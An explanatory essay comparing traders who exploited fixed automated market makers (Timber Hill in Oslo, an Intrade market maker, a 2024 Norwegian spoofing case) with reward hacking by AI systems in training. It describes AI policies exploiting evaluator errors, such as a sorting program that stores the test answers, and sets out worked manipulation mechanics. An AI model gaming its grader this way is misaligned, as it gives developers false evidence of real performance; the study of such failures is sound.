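# How adaptive participants exploit fixed automated counterparties, and what this shows about reward hacking

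## What a fixed automated counterparty is and how one is exploited

A fixed automated counterparty is a program that deals with other parties by a rule that does not change during those dealings. The program may buy and sell shares, rank entries in a competition, play a board game, or score the answers of an AI system in training. An adaptive participant is a person, another program or an AI system that changes its behaviour based on how the counterparty responds. If the rule gives a wrong response in some situation, an adaptive participant can find that situation and return to it for as long as it benefits from it. Two traders in Oslo did this to a share-trading program in 2007 and 2008. AI systems also do this to the programs that grade them, which researchers call reward hacking.

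Economists have been writing about the market version of the problem since at least 1971. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the AI version. Whether the protections used in markets could help the people who train AI systems depends on how alike the two kinds of counterparty are.

### Market makers

A market maker is a trader or program that always offers both to buy and to sell, at prices it sets. It buys at one price, the bid, and sells at a higher price, the ask. The difference between them is the spread. Other traders can buy or sell immediately, and the market maker earns the spread.

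In *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, a New York Stock Exchange guide, Poser gives the example of a market maker that buys 200 shares at $100.00 from someone who wants to sell immediately, then offers them at $100.02. If a buyer turns up, the market maker makes two cents a share, or $4. If the seller's order had been larger, the market maker might instead have ended up with 300 shares bought at $100.00 while other traders offered the same share at $99.98.

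An automated market maker is fixed if its rule for setting prices stays the same, even though the prices themselves change constantly. Poser writes the rule of an electronic market maker as S = f(I, V, M, N), where the spread S depends on the firm's inventory, net supply and demand, price momentum and news. The quotes change with these inputs all day, but the function f stays the same until somebody edits the program. A much cruder program might raise both its prices by one cent after every purchase and lower them by one cent after every sale. Its prices change with every trade, but anyone who watches it for ten minutes can work out what it will quote next.

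### Evaluators in AI training

An AI system chooses its outputs using a policy, a rule usually implemented as a neural network. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator gives each output a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The two common kinds of evaluator are reward models and verifiers.

A reward model is a network that predicts how good an output is. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers train the network on many such pairs until it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and it then scores new answers without human readers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can also have another AI model compare the answers, in which case the scores inherit that model's blind spots.

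A verifier accepts or rejects. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists. The verifier runs the program on ten lists and returns 1 if all ten come back in order, and 0 otherwise. (A program that merely stores the ten sorted lists and looks them up would also get a 1.)

A reward model or a set of tests is a fixed counterparty in the same sense as the market maker, as long as nobody retrains the model or edits the tests, because the rule that turns outputs into scores stays the same.

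### Proxy reward, true objective and reward hacking

Developers want answers that are true and useful, or software that works. They cannot compute these qualities directly, so they train on a score they can compute, called the proxy reward. The quality they mean this score to measure is the true objective.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward. The owner of a three-room house values each clean room at 1, but suppose the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2. Training that shifts the robot from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy reward but leaves the owner worse off. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable whenever two policies exist that the proxy and the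 true reward rank in opposite orders. A proxy can omit a room without being hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such pair exists.

This standard is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all possible policies, including those that choose partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank all policies identically. Almost any evaluator is therefore hackable in principle, so hackability alone is weak evidence that a particular training run has gone wrong.

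*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from the behaviour designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. It defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Hacking has occurred if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people drive. A controller that raises average speed in some strange way may break that correlation.

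This threshold is useful but I would not want it as the whole definition

Checking whether quality falls as the proxy reward rises is too narrow a test for reward hacking, because it misses exploits that leave quality unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar sign, a proxy that rises while independently assessed performance falls, and notes the same exception. The program that looks up ten stored lists is an example of this exception, since its score rose from 0 to 1 but it may be no worse at sorting than what came before it. A broader definition, which covers both kinds of exploit, is that reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without the intended gain in the true objective. Detecting it requires measuring the true objective separately, since the proxy reward on its own looks like success.

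Hacking often appears late in training. Wang and colleagues explain that high scores tend to go with real quality early on. Harder optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, which the evaluator scores unreliably. The proxy reward keeps climbing while the true reward levels off or collapses.

Developers often penalise the policy for moving far from where it started. They usually measure that movement with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the trained policy's outputs. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. Suppose the starting policy opens one answer in a hundred with a compliment, the trained policy opens one in two that way, and nothing else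 differs. The KL divergence is then about 1.6, using natural logarithms. Developers subtract some multiple of this number from the reward, so a change in behaviour is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than the penalty.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this should help because the proxy correlates with the true reward on behaviour like the base policy's, so a policy that stays close to the base policy stays where the proxy is informative. They also argue for a different measure, which compares the situations a policy gets into as well as the actions it picks, and which prevented hacking better in their experiments. KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, not whether the move was an improvement.

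### Three ways to lose

A fixed counterparty can lose because the participant knows something the rule does not take into account, because the participant can profit by leading the rule through a cycle, or because the code contains an error. These causes need different remedies.

The classic danger for a market maker is trading with customers who have better information. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, point out that a customer who accepts the quoted price may be doing so because they know something the market maker does not. The market maker loses money to these customers and has to recover it from those who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, through the spread between its buying and selling prices.

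Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $99 or $101, and a quarter of customers know which. The rest buy or sell at random. The market maker breaks even with an ask of $100.25 and a bid of $99.75. An informed buyer pays $100.25 for a share worth $101, so the market maker loses 75 cents. An uninformed buyer pays the same for a share worth $100 on average, so the market maker gains 25 cents, and there are three uninformed customers for every informed one. If more customers are informed, the spread has to widen. Glosten and Milgrom show that it can become so wide that nobody trades.

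A trader can exploit a market maker using public information. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) studies stale quotes, which still bind the market maker after the price has visibly moved elsewhere. A trader only has to act slightly faster than the market maker to profit from one. A policy can exploit a reward model in a comparable way when it produces a mistake the model cannot detect, but the reward model, unlike a market maker, has no uninformed customers from whom to make up the loss.

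An exploiter can profit from a cycle of trades without knowing better than the counterparty what anything is worth. Philosophers call the pure form a money pump, a cycle of trades that returns the victim to the starting position with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a work on rational choice, gives the example of a professor who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each switch to a preferred contract, so after three switches the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. The professor could have foreseen all of this, and the fault lies in the preferences. A person who looks ahead can escape this simple version by refusing the second switch, but a program that assesses each trade on its own cannot.

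Huberman and Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* considers a trader who has no opinion about where the share price is going but knows exactly how trades move it. Suppose the price starts at $10 and rises by $1 for every share the trader buys in the first two rounds, but doesn't move in response to trades in the third. The trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12, spending $23 and receiving $24. Buying ten shares in each of the first two rounds costs $500, and selling all twenty in the third brings in $600. Ignoring fees and random price movements, the profit in dollars is the square of the number of shares bought per round, whatever the opening price.

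The response in that example is exploitable because it changes between rounds, but a response that never changes can also be exploited. Huberman and Stanzl prove that if trades move the price permanently, and in the same way every time, only a linear response, where doubling the order doubles the movement, rules out profitable round trips when enough trades are possible. If buying 100 shares raises the price more than selling 100 lowers it, the trader can profit by buying repeatedly and then selling repeatedly. If small orders move the price more per share than large ones, the trader can profit by buying in small lots and selling in large ones.

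A trader can learn to exploit a fixed pricing formula without knowing it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests a reinforcement-learning program in a simulated market where prices respond to trades according to a fixed, non-linear formula. The program observed its holdings, the time, the price and its reward, but not the formula. After 500 practice episodes, it had settled on buying for twenty steps and selling everything on the last, which made money at intermediate volatility. At the highest volatility, which was based on Microsoft's share price, it made no statistically significant profit over 1,000 test runs, and neither did the best strategy the researchers could compute with full knowledge of the formula. The flaw was still there, but random price movements obscured the gain from exploiting it.

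A policy in training often does not need a cycle, because a frozen reward model gives the same output the same score every time. A market maker that raises its price after each purchase would instead charge a repeat buyer more.

Errors in the code differ from flaws in the rule, because the intended rule may be sound and a patch can fix the bug without changing it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists the exploitation of bugs in the environment as one of six categories of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling and did so well that it broke the simulator. The distinction is not always clear, though. The ten-list sorting test runs exactly as its author wrote it, and one could reasonably call it either a bad rule or careless programming.

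### Five questions for each case

The same five questions help to take any such episode apart. The three-round trade from Huberman and Stanzl shows what the answers look like.

1. **What was fixed?** In the example it is the schedule of price movements: a dollar a share in the first two rounds, then nothing. The price itself moves.
2. **What feedback did the participant get?** Someone who sees every price or score can map a rule quickly. Rare or noisy results make it slower. The trader in the example knows the schedule from the start.
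3. **Which response was wrong?** The price should have fallen when the trader sold, and it stayed at $12.
4. **How did the participant extract the gain?** A wrong price costs nothing until somebody trades on it. Here the trader has to buy first, at rising prices, and makes the money on the final sale.
5. **What stopped it?** It might be a cap on losses, an owner who notices, or a participant who runs out of money. Nothing in the example does, and the profit grows with the square of the amount the trader buys.

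## Timber Hill's share-trading program in Oslo, 2007 to 2008

Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders made a combined NOK 400,000 or so by trading against an automated market maker on the Oslo Stock Exchange. The program belonged to Timber Hill (Europe) AG, part of the American broker Interactive Brokers. The program changed its prices after every trade, regardless of the trade's size. Norway's Supreme Court set out these facts in its judgment of 2 May 2012 (Høyesterett, 2012, HR-2012-00919-A), which ended a criminal case against the two men. All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but three voted to acquit.

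The traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, did not know each other and found the weakness independently. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, with a gross gain of NOK 243,000. They charged Larsen with 30 instances between 9 January and 14 March 2008, with a gross gain of NOK 156,442. Each trader's gain averaged between NOK 5,000 and NOK 6,000 per instance, before brokers' fees. Most attempts made money, but some lost money.

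### What the traders noticed

Timber Hill's program normally kept an order to buy and an order to sell open in each stock throughout the trading day. It raised both prices when somebody bought from it and lowered both when somebody sold to it. This was reasonable, since the other trader might be better informed. But the program moved its prices whatever the size of the trade, even though a purchase of ten shares is a much weaker reason to charge more than a purchase of ten thousand.

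Even when a buyer took only some of the shares on offer, the program cancelled the rest of its order and entered a new one at a higher price. Normally a buyer has to buy all the shares offered at one price before paying the next, but here a buyer could push the price up by buying only a few.

Neither man had seen the program's code. They watched the orders and trades in shares that few people traded, and guessed that a computer was on the other side. After a purchase, they also received confirmation that the seller was Timber Hill. Information Age reported in October 2010 that Larsen had told a Norwegian newspaper the system was "fairly obvious". He said, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

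### Buying, nudging and selling back

In a typical round, the trader began by buying a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's selling price, before any of the trader's orders had moved it. The program responded by raising its buying and selling prices.

The trader then bought a few shares at the new, higher price, fewer than the program was offering, and the program raised its prices again. The trader repeated this until the program's buying price was far enough above the cost of the original block to make selling it worthwhile.

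In the last phase, the trader sold everything back to Timber Hill, this time filling the program's orders in full. If one sale was not enough, the trader made several. The program lowered its prices as the trader sold, so the last shares sold for less than the first.

To see where the money came from, suppose a program offers to buy a share at 99 kroner and sell one at 100, and moves both prices by 0.5 kroner after each trade. It has at least 1,000 shares for sale at the start and will buy 530 at a time.

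| Trader's action | Price | Cash in or out | Program's bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buys 1,000 | 100.0 | −100,000 | 99.5 and 100.5 |
| Buys 10 | 100.5 | −1,005 | 100.0 and 101.0 |
| Buys 10 | 101.0 | −1,010 | 100.5 and 101.5 |
| Buys 10 | 101.5 | −1,015 | 101.0 and 102.0 |
| Buys 10 | 102.0 | −1,020 | 101.5 and 102.5 |
| Buys 10 | 102.5 | −1,025 | 102.0 and 103.0 |
| Buys 10 | 103.0 | −1,030 | 102.5 and 103.5 |
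| Sells 530 | 102.5 | +54,325 | 102.0 and 103.0 |
| Sells 530 | 102.0 | +54,060 | 101.5 and 102.5 |

The trader pays 106,105 kroner, receives 108,385 and gains 2,280. Almost all of this comes from the first 1,000 shares, which cost 100 each and sell for 102.25 on average. The 60 shares that pushed the price up cost 101.75 on average, so the trader gains 30 kroner on them.

The trader needs at least two small purchases to overcome the spread. He or she would lose 245 by stopping after one and gain 250 by stopping after two.

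The large sales matter as much as the small purchases. If the program had bought at most 100 shares at a time, selling 1,060 shares would have taken eleven trades, each pushing the bid down by another 0.5, and the trader would have finished 5 kroner short.

At the end of the table, both sides hold as many shares as when they started, but the program's quotes are 2.5 kroner higher. If the program is now willing to buy 1,000 shares at once, the trader can reverse the trick: sell 1,000 borrowed shares at 101.5, sell 10 at each of six lower prices, then buy everything back in two lots at 99 and 99.5. That earns another 2,280 kroner and returns the quotes to 99 and 100. The two rounds together are a money pump in the strict sense, and the trader can repeat them. Larsen and Veiby also used the reverse pattern, though there is no sign in the judgment that they combined the two rounds this way.

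### A response in proportion to volume

The profit disappears if the price movement depends on the size of the trade. Suppose both prices move share by share as an order fills, rising by 0.0005 kroner for each share bought and falling by the same amount for each share sold. A thousand shares still move the prices by 0.5 kroner.

Buying 1,060 shares now raises the ask from 100 to 100.53, so the trader pays an average of 100.265. Selling them lowers the bid from 99.53 back to 99, so the trader receives an average of 99.265. The trader loses the spread of one krone a share, or 1,060 kroner in all. Splitting the purchase into small lots makes no difference, because the price depends only on the net number of shares the program has sold, a property called path independence.

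A proportional response would have protected the program only if it also priced orders share by share. If the program filled a whole order at the opening price, whatever its size, a trader could buy 3,000 shares at 100, which would lift the bid to 100.5, and then sell all 3,000 at that price for a gain of 1,500.

This fits Huberman and Stanzl's result that only a linear response rules out profitable round trips when price effects are permanent. Timber Hill's rule was far from linear, since a tiny order could move the price as much as a large one.

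### Thin trading and speed

The shares were Hafslund series B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell series B, all illiquid, meaning that few people traded them. This was central to the scheme because once a trader had pushed up Timber Hill's bid, any other shareholder could have sold to the program at the raised price. That would have reduced the trader's gain and sent the quotes back down. The traders therefore had to finish the whole chain of trades quickly, often within a few minutes.

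They carried risk during those minutes because they owned the shares. In a heavily traded share, the risk would have been much larger, and the same flaw in the program might have been worth very little.

The thin trading also made the pattern easy to spot. In *Robotsaken*, slides for a seminar on the case, Falkenberg Kjøde (2010) reported that only three exchange members had taken part in all the suspicious episodes. Those three accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the volume in most episodes. The exchange examined well over 100 episodes, and 72 reached court.

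The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms from December 2007, and in February 2008 the surveillance department assigned a dedicated case officer to the matter. On 14 March, trading in Odfjell became so heavy and the price so volatile that the head of the department halted it. Larsen later said the trouble began when he was "bored in Florida", waiting for his family to wake up, and placed some larger trades, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprint of a Financial Times report.

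The halt protected the market for a while but did not fix the program, and the charges against Veiby cover another two weeks after the halt. Timber Hill removed the opportunity for good when it stopped adjusting its prices after every transaction. Before that change, it had adjusted them even when the other side took only part of an order.

The invented example shows why such a change works. Suppose the program deals in lots of 1,000 shares and moves its prices by 0.5 only after someone trades a full lot. Raising the bid to 102.5 now means buying 7,000 shares, at prices from 100 to 103. Selling them back lowers the bid one step per lot, from 102.5 to 99.5, and the trader loses 3,500 kroner. Pushing the price up is no longer cheap, because the trader has to buy as many shares at each higher price as at the first.

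### From conviction to acquittal

The exchange reported the trades to the financial regulator, and the case then went to the police. Prosecutors brought charges in June 2010. An official at Økokrim, Norway's economic crime authority, called the trades "deliberate manipulation against the computer", while Veiby denied any intent to manipulate prices in the legal sense, according to Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm*.

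On 12 October 2010 the Oslo district court convicted both men. It gave Veiby a suspended prison sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and confiscated NOK 165,000 and NOK 105,000 respectively. In the reasons quoted in Falkenberg Kjøde's slides, the court based its decision on the small purchases in the middle of each round, which the traders made only to provoke a reaction from the program. The court also noted that the prosecutors had accused the men of misleading the market through their trades with Timber Hill, not of misleading Timber Hill itself.

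By the time of the appeal, the parties disputed only the law, not the facts. The appeal court acquitted on 18 October 2011. The prosecutors then appealed to the Supreme Court and lost by three votes to two.

### Was it manipulation?

Norwegian law at the time banned transactions that gave false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secured a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Judge Webster, who wrote the majority opinion, found that the trades did both.

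The defence could point out that most day traders do not want to own a company and only want to profit from swings in its share price. Webster accepted this but thought these two differed from ordinary speculators because they created a swing instead of betting on one. They deliberately triggered an automatic response, and the resulting prices came from that response rather than from normal supply and demand.

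The appeal court had thought that a trader "secured" an artificial price only if it lasted for some time. Webster rejected that, relying on a 2011 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found one second long enough. The trader in that case had held a share at 73 euros for that second and bought 4,350 shares, and the price soon settled at 80.15 euros.

Norwegian criminal law, however, has a general reservation that exempts conduct a statute's wording covers but the legislature never meant to punish. Webster gave the example of an investor who wants a large holding but places only small orders to avoid driving up the price. Those orders give a misleading picture of demand, but nobody thinks they should be a crime.

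Several things counted against the traders here too. They clearly intended to move the price and had no respectable purpose in doing so. The regulations also specifically mention price changes that someone causes in a short time and then reverses. In the traders' favor, the court-appointed experts and a number of people in the market regarded the conduct as generally accepted. The traders had given no false information and had acted openly. They were small traders who had done little harm to the market, and Timber Hill had dropped an irrational way of setting prices as a result. Webster acquitted them "under tvil" (with doubt), and Judges Endresen and Falkanger agreed.

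The argument that the trades were open is weaker than it first sounds. Anyone could see them, but other investors could see only which broker had carried them out, and could not be sure that one person was behind the whole series. Webster herself wrote that it took a trained eye to recognise what was happening. The experts argued that a rational observer would become suspicious of somebody who kept buying at higher prices without using up the cheaper shares. That may be true of a professional who has seen the pattern several times, but it is less obviously true of somebody looking at Odfjell for the first time that morning.

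Harm was also in dispute. The majority relied on the experts' view that the small purchases gave other traders no reason to think the share was underpriced, and that the effect therefore ended with each short episode. Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, mentioned that the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's own products. This shows that the disturbance reached others, but the court had no proof that anyone except Timber Hill lost money.

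Tønder agreed with Webster about the wording of the ban but disagreed about the exception. Norway had adopted these rules to match the rest of the European Economic Area, so he wanted to keep any unwritten exception narrow. The traders had created artificial prices purely for profit, and the regulator had never accepted the practice. He did not believe that exposing a flaw excused them, because they had kept using it until they were found out, when they could have told the regulator.

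The defence said that the two men had merely taken advantage of a bad participant, which is legal. Tønder replied that a person who traded like this would soon notice the constant losses and stop. A program cannot correct itself in that way, so the losses continue until the people responsible for it notice. This allowed the traders to continue for months.

This seems right as a description of what happened, but it doesn't settle whether the trades were criminal. One could just as well conclude that the owner of such a program should watch it more closely. Judge Tjomsland sided with Tønder.

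### Leaving a flaw in place as a business decision

Webster added that a firm may be making a sound commercial decision when it runs a trading program that rational counterparties can exploit and treats their gains as a cost of doing business. A better program might cost more than the flaws in the existing one. She had misgivings about using the criminal law to limit how other investors may adapt to a program that a firm has chosen for such reasons.

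The sums in this case make the idea plausible. The traders' combined gross gain over four months was about $65,000, at the exchange rate Financial Planning used in 2010. This would have to be compared with what the program earned from the spread, but the judgment gives no figure for that. The court also made no finding that Timber Hill had known about the flaw and decided to tolerate it.

Even if the flaw cost Timber Hill little while two people were using it, the losses would have grown. Nothing in the pricing rule limited the total loss, and a trader needed no special equipment to join in. The district court had a similar concern for the market, that the practice would spread if the courts allowed it. A firm's likely losses from such a flaw depend on how many people find it and how soon the firm notices them.

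Some members of the public thought Timber Hill should be held responsible for its program. According to Falkenberg Kjøde, the exchange received many enquiries about whether a firm that lets a machine trade has a duty of care. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company, but according to the slides, the exchange's membership rules might apply.

### The dispute since 2012

The acquittal did not give traders a general licence to manipulate programs. A month after the judgment, Knudsen (2012), who had prosecuted the case, asked in his slides, *Robotsaken*, whether traders could now do as they liked in markets where the counterparty is a robot. He stressed that each case needs its own assessment and that even the majority had been in doubt. *Grensen mellom legitime markedsstrategier og markedsmanipulasjon ved HFT-handel* (2015), a University of Oslo law thesis, notes that a split decision would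 normally count for less as a precedent, but treats this one as central because there are so few others.

A more recent case tested how far it reaches. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, penalized a trader in *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* for conduct between March 2024 and October 2025. This trader also moved the quotes of automated systems in illiquid shares, but used orders that were not meant to be filled.

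On the morning of 12 August 2024, for instance, the trader entered a series of sell orders in the shipping company Eidesvik Offshore. Other participants, apparently including an algorithm, lowered their selling prices in response, and the lowest fell from 17.96 to 17.78 kroner. The trader then bought at 17.76 and began cancelling the sell orders one second later. A series of buy orders pushed the price up, and within about a minute the trader was selling at 18.08. In 55 minutes the trader entered or changed orders 644 times, made 33 trades and gained NOK 10,189. Beichmann and Skaane (2026) presented the case at a June 2026 seminar, in *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon*, and pointed out that none of the 33 trades went in the direction of the original orders.

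This exploit is cheaper than the one from 2008. Larsen and Veiby had to buy some shares each time they wanted to raise Timber Hill's price. If a program responds to orders as well as trades, a trader can move its price without buying anything, as long as nobody accepts the order before the trader withdraws it.

Finanstilsynet rejected the comparison with the 2012 acquittal partly because Larsen and Veiby had made real trades, while this trader had mostly placed and withdrawn orders. The regulator added that the newer EU Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation more broadly than the rules that applied in 2008, and that the trader's conduct was not, in its view, generally accepted in the market. It did not have to decide whether real trades like Larsen's and Veiby's would still be lawful under the new rules.

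## A subsidised market maker on Intrade, 2008

Timber Hill's pricing rule put no limit on what the firm could lose. In January 2008, while the two traders in Oslo were still at work, an American blogger and stock trader named Peter McCluskey launched a market-making program that could lose at most about $42,000 across six contracts. He expected it to lose money and announced the limit. In October a trader found a bug in the program and exploited it until the program ran out of credit and shut down.

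The program ran on Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland where people bet real money on public events. Contracts traded at prices between 0 and 100, and 100 stood for $10. McCluskey (2008), in *subsidized intrade contracts conditional on presidential election*, hoped that prices would show how that year's US presidential election was likely to affect the world. Hardly anyone trades contracts on such questions, so someone who has studied one may find nobody to bet against. A market maker solves this, and the money it loses to well-informed traders pays them for their research.

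### What the contracts paid

Two of the six contracts concerned election day. One paid out if the price of oil futures moved in the same direction as Intrade's price for a Democratic victory, and the other did the same for Treasury bond futures. A price above 50 for the oil contract therefore suggested that traders expected a Democratic victory to raise oil prices.

The other four contracts came in two pairs. The troop contracts paid one point for every 2,000 US troops in Iraq on 30 June 2010, and the debt contracts paid one point for every $10 billion added to the federal debt over a year. Both were capped at 100 points. In each pair, one contract paid out only if a Democrat became president and the other only if somebody else did. The losing contract expired at zero.

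The price of such a contract combines two forecasts. If a Democrat has a 60 per cent chance of winning and would keep 100,000 troops in Iraq, the Democratic troop contract is worth 60 per cent of 50 points, or 30. Dividing 30 by 0.6 recovers the troop forecast of 50 points, which McCluskey called the implied price.

### A rule that waited for full orders

McCluskey took the pricing algorithm from the economist Robin Hanson, who had outlined it in a magazine article in the early 1990s. On the four paired contracts, the program offered to buy 115 contracts at 48.80 and to sell 115 at 51.20. The project page, *Automated Market Maker for certain Intrade contracts* (2008), links to a list of the prices the program could use. The program moved up one line on the list when somebody bought all 115 contracts, and down one line when somebody sold it all 115. If a trader took only part of an order,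 the program was supposed to leave its prices unchanged.

Larsen and Veiby's method should have failed against this rule, since buying ten contracts would not have moved the price at all. Buying all 115 would have moved it, but without any profit. By late July the Democratic debt contract stood at 51.2 to buy and 53.7 to sell, one line above the opening prices, so the program's new buying price was its old selling price. A trader who bought 115 contracts at 51.2 and sold them straight back would have broken even. (McCluskey later wondered whether this was too generous. In *An Improved Automated Market Maker* (2010) he suspected that a program would do better if it could profit when the market returned to an earlier state.)

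The worst loss on each of these four contracts was $7,906.25. The program lost the most if traders pushed its price all the way to the correct extreme, but each step in that direction brought a smaller possible loss per contract than the one before. On the oil and bond contracts, it offered 38 contracts at a time and could lose $5,187.76 on each. (The project page has $5,193.84.)

### The October exploit

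On the night of 25 October, ten days before the election, a trader manipulated the price of the Democratic troop contract until Intrade refused one of the program's orders for lack of credit. The program then shut down. McCluskey reported this the next day in *Automated Market Maker Problems* and traced the problem to the way the program handled partly executed orders. The manipulation looked almost identical to scenarios he had analysed and thought he had guarded against.

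He did not explain the bug any further, but mishandling partial orders could make a program lose more than its announced maximum. Suppose the program treats a partial purchase as a complete one. A trader buys 115 contracts at 51.2, then one at 53.7 and one at 56.2, and the program now offers to buy 115 at 56.2. Selling the original block at that price earns about $57, and the trader can start again. The Oslo trade worked the same way. Or suppose the program replaces a partly filled order with a fresh one for 115 contracts at the same price. A trader could then repeatedly buy 114 contracts without the price ever rising.

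The traders in Oslo had to guess the rule from its behaviour, but McCluskey had published his program's source code, along with his list of prices and a log of trades. Anyone looking for a mistake could read the code. It is not known whether the October trader did.

McCluskey did not publish how much he lost to the bug. That summer, replying to comments on an Overcoming Bias post, he wrote that two of the contracts would expire at zero after the election and that he would lose "nearly $8000 on those". This was the expected cost of the subsidy, three months before anybody exploited the bug, so it does not include that loss. He probably meant nearly $8,000 on each, since the program loses close to its maximum on a contract that traders push down to zero.

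His later decisions do not show the amount either. He planned to restore as much of the order size as he could without adding money to the account. This suggests that money was short, but ordinary trading had also been using up the account since January.

The limited credit in the program's Intrade account stopped the trader. The limit calculated from the algorithm could not, because it held only if the program followed the algorithm. The credit limit worked despite the error in the code, but it did so by leaving the program unable to trade, even with customers who wanted to make an honest bet on troop levels that night.

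The October exploit does not refute Hanson's claim in *Idea Futures* that the algorithm could "function indefinitely and not be cheated by clever combinations of traders", because the bug was in extra code that McCluskey had to write for a situation Hanson's mathematical appendix doesn't cover. The appendix assumes that a trader either takes or leaves a fixed quantity, but Intrade allowed traders to take part of an order. Others who put Hanson's ideas into practice had to take similar care. *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, which describes a related design used for many markets at Microsoft, deals separately with rounding errors and with errors that let traders cheat.

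### A week of tiny orders

McCluskey first responded by cutting the order size to one contract. Nobody can fill only part of an order for one contract, so this removed the opportunity without fixing the code. It also removed nearly all of the liquidity, the amount people could trade without moving the price much.

By 1 November he had changed the software in a way he thought should fix the bug, and had restored about half the earlier liquidity without adding money. In *Automated Market Maker Changes* (2008), he also said that he was not making the new software public yet but expected to before the end of the month. On the morning after the election, he raised the program's prices for the Democratic troop contract by hand to free up funds. Slow responses from Intrade's systems then left the software unable to do anything useful.

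McCluskey had wondered whether the subsidy was itself keeping prices wrong by making them too expensive to correct, and the cut in order size accidentally tested this. A trader who thought the opening price too low had to spend $589 to raise it by one step when 115 contracts were on offer at each step, but only $5.12 when one contract was on offer. Liquidity was lower by a factor of 115 for most of the last week of October. Prices became more volatile, but McCluskey saw little sign that they became more efficient.

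This is weak evidence that the large orders had been harmless. It covers only one week, just before an election, and a handful of contracts that few people traded. Cutting the order size also made it much less profitable to correct a price. If the program could lose at most $7,906.25 on a paired contract with orders of 115, it could lose only about $69 with orders of one, and a share of that is too little for most people to research American troop levels.

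McCluskey saw both sides of this problem again in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. He recalled in a later post on prediction markets that the market maker in his first year there was so generous that traders made plenty of money by pushing prices in fairly obvious directions. The next year the market maker offered less, and prices quickly reached a rough consensus, but traders then had little incentive to refine it.

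### Whether the prices were informative

In July 2008, the Overcoming Bias post *Intrade's Conditional Prediction Markets* called the general concept behind the experiment "a rather spectacular success". It compared McCluskey's contracts with an unsubsidised set on economic growth, unemployment and crime, which seemed never to have traded. McCluskey disagreed in the comments. A few of the unsubsidised contracts had traded, including one he had bought and sold himself in June, and one of his own contracts had a price that made no sense.

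That contract was the one on government debt under a non-Democrat. On 28 July the program or another trader was bidding 34.4 for it, while a bet against a Democratic victory cost at most 33.3. If a Democrat won, both paid nothing. Otherwise, the debt contract paid at most 100 and the bet against the Democrats paid exactly 100. So anyone could sell the debt contract, bet against the Democrats and keep at least 1.1 points, or 11 cents a pair before fees, without having an opinion about debt.

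By September the troop contracts had gone wrong in a different way. Eddy Elfenbein, a stock-market blogger, noticed that the Democratic contract stood at 45 and the Republican one at 34, although Obama and McCain were about equally likely to win. In *Curious Intrade Contract*, Elfenbein (2008) asked whether traders expected McCain to withdraw more troops, and suggested that the market might be inefficient. A reader then persuaded him that he had misread the prices, but dividing each price by the candidate's chance of winning shows that his first reading was correct.

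| | 28 July | 10 September |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a Democratic victory | 67% | about 50% |
| Troop contract, Democrat | 41.3–43.8 | 45 |
| Implied troops under a Democrat | about 127,000 | about 180,000 |
| Troop contract, non-Democrat | 32.1–34.3 | 34 |
| Implied troops under a non-Democrat | about 201,000 | about 136,000 |

The contract prices had hardly moved in six weeks, although the election odds had. It is much more likely that nobody had bothered to update the prices than that traders had reversed their view of which candidate would keep more troops in Iraq, as the prices implied if taken literally.

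After the election, McCluskey tested the four paired contracts more systematically in *How well did the subsidies that I provided for some Intrade contracts* (2008). An implied price above 100 is impossible in an efficient market, but the non-Democratic debt contract had one about 48 per cent of the time and the non-Democratic troop contract about 22 per cent. The Democratic contracts stayed below 100, partly because their prices were nearer 50 and it took less money to keep them consistent.

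He also correlated the implied prices with the price of a Democratic victory. Most changes in a candidate's chances have little to do with troops or debt, so he expected correlations closer to 0 than to 1. Over most periods they were above 0.6, and often above 0.8. He could not see any effect of the financial crisis on the debt forecasts either, although a serious recession should have raised expected borrowing whoever won. He concluded that the four contracts had provided no valuable information about the effects of the election.

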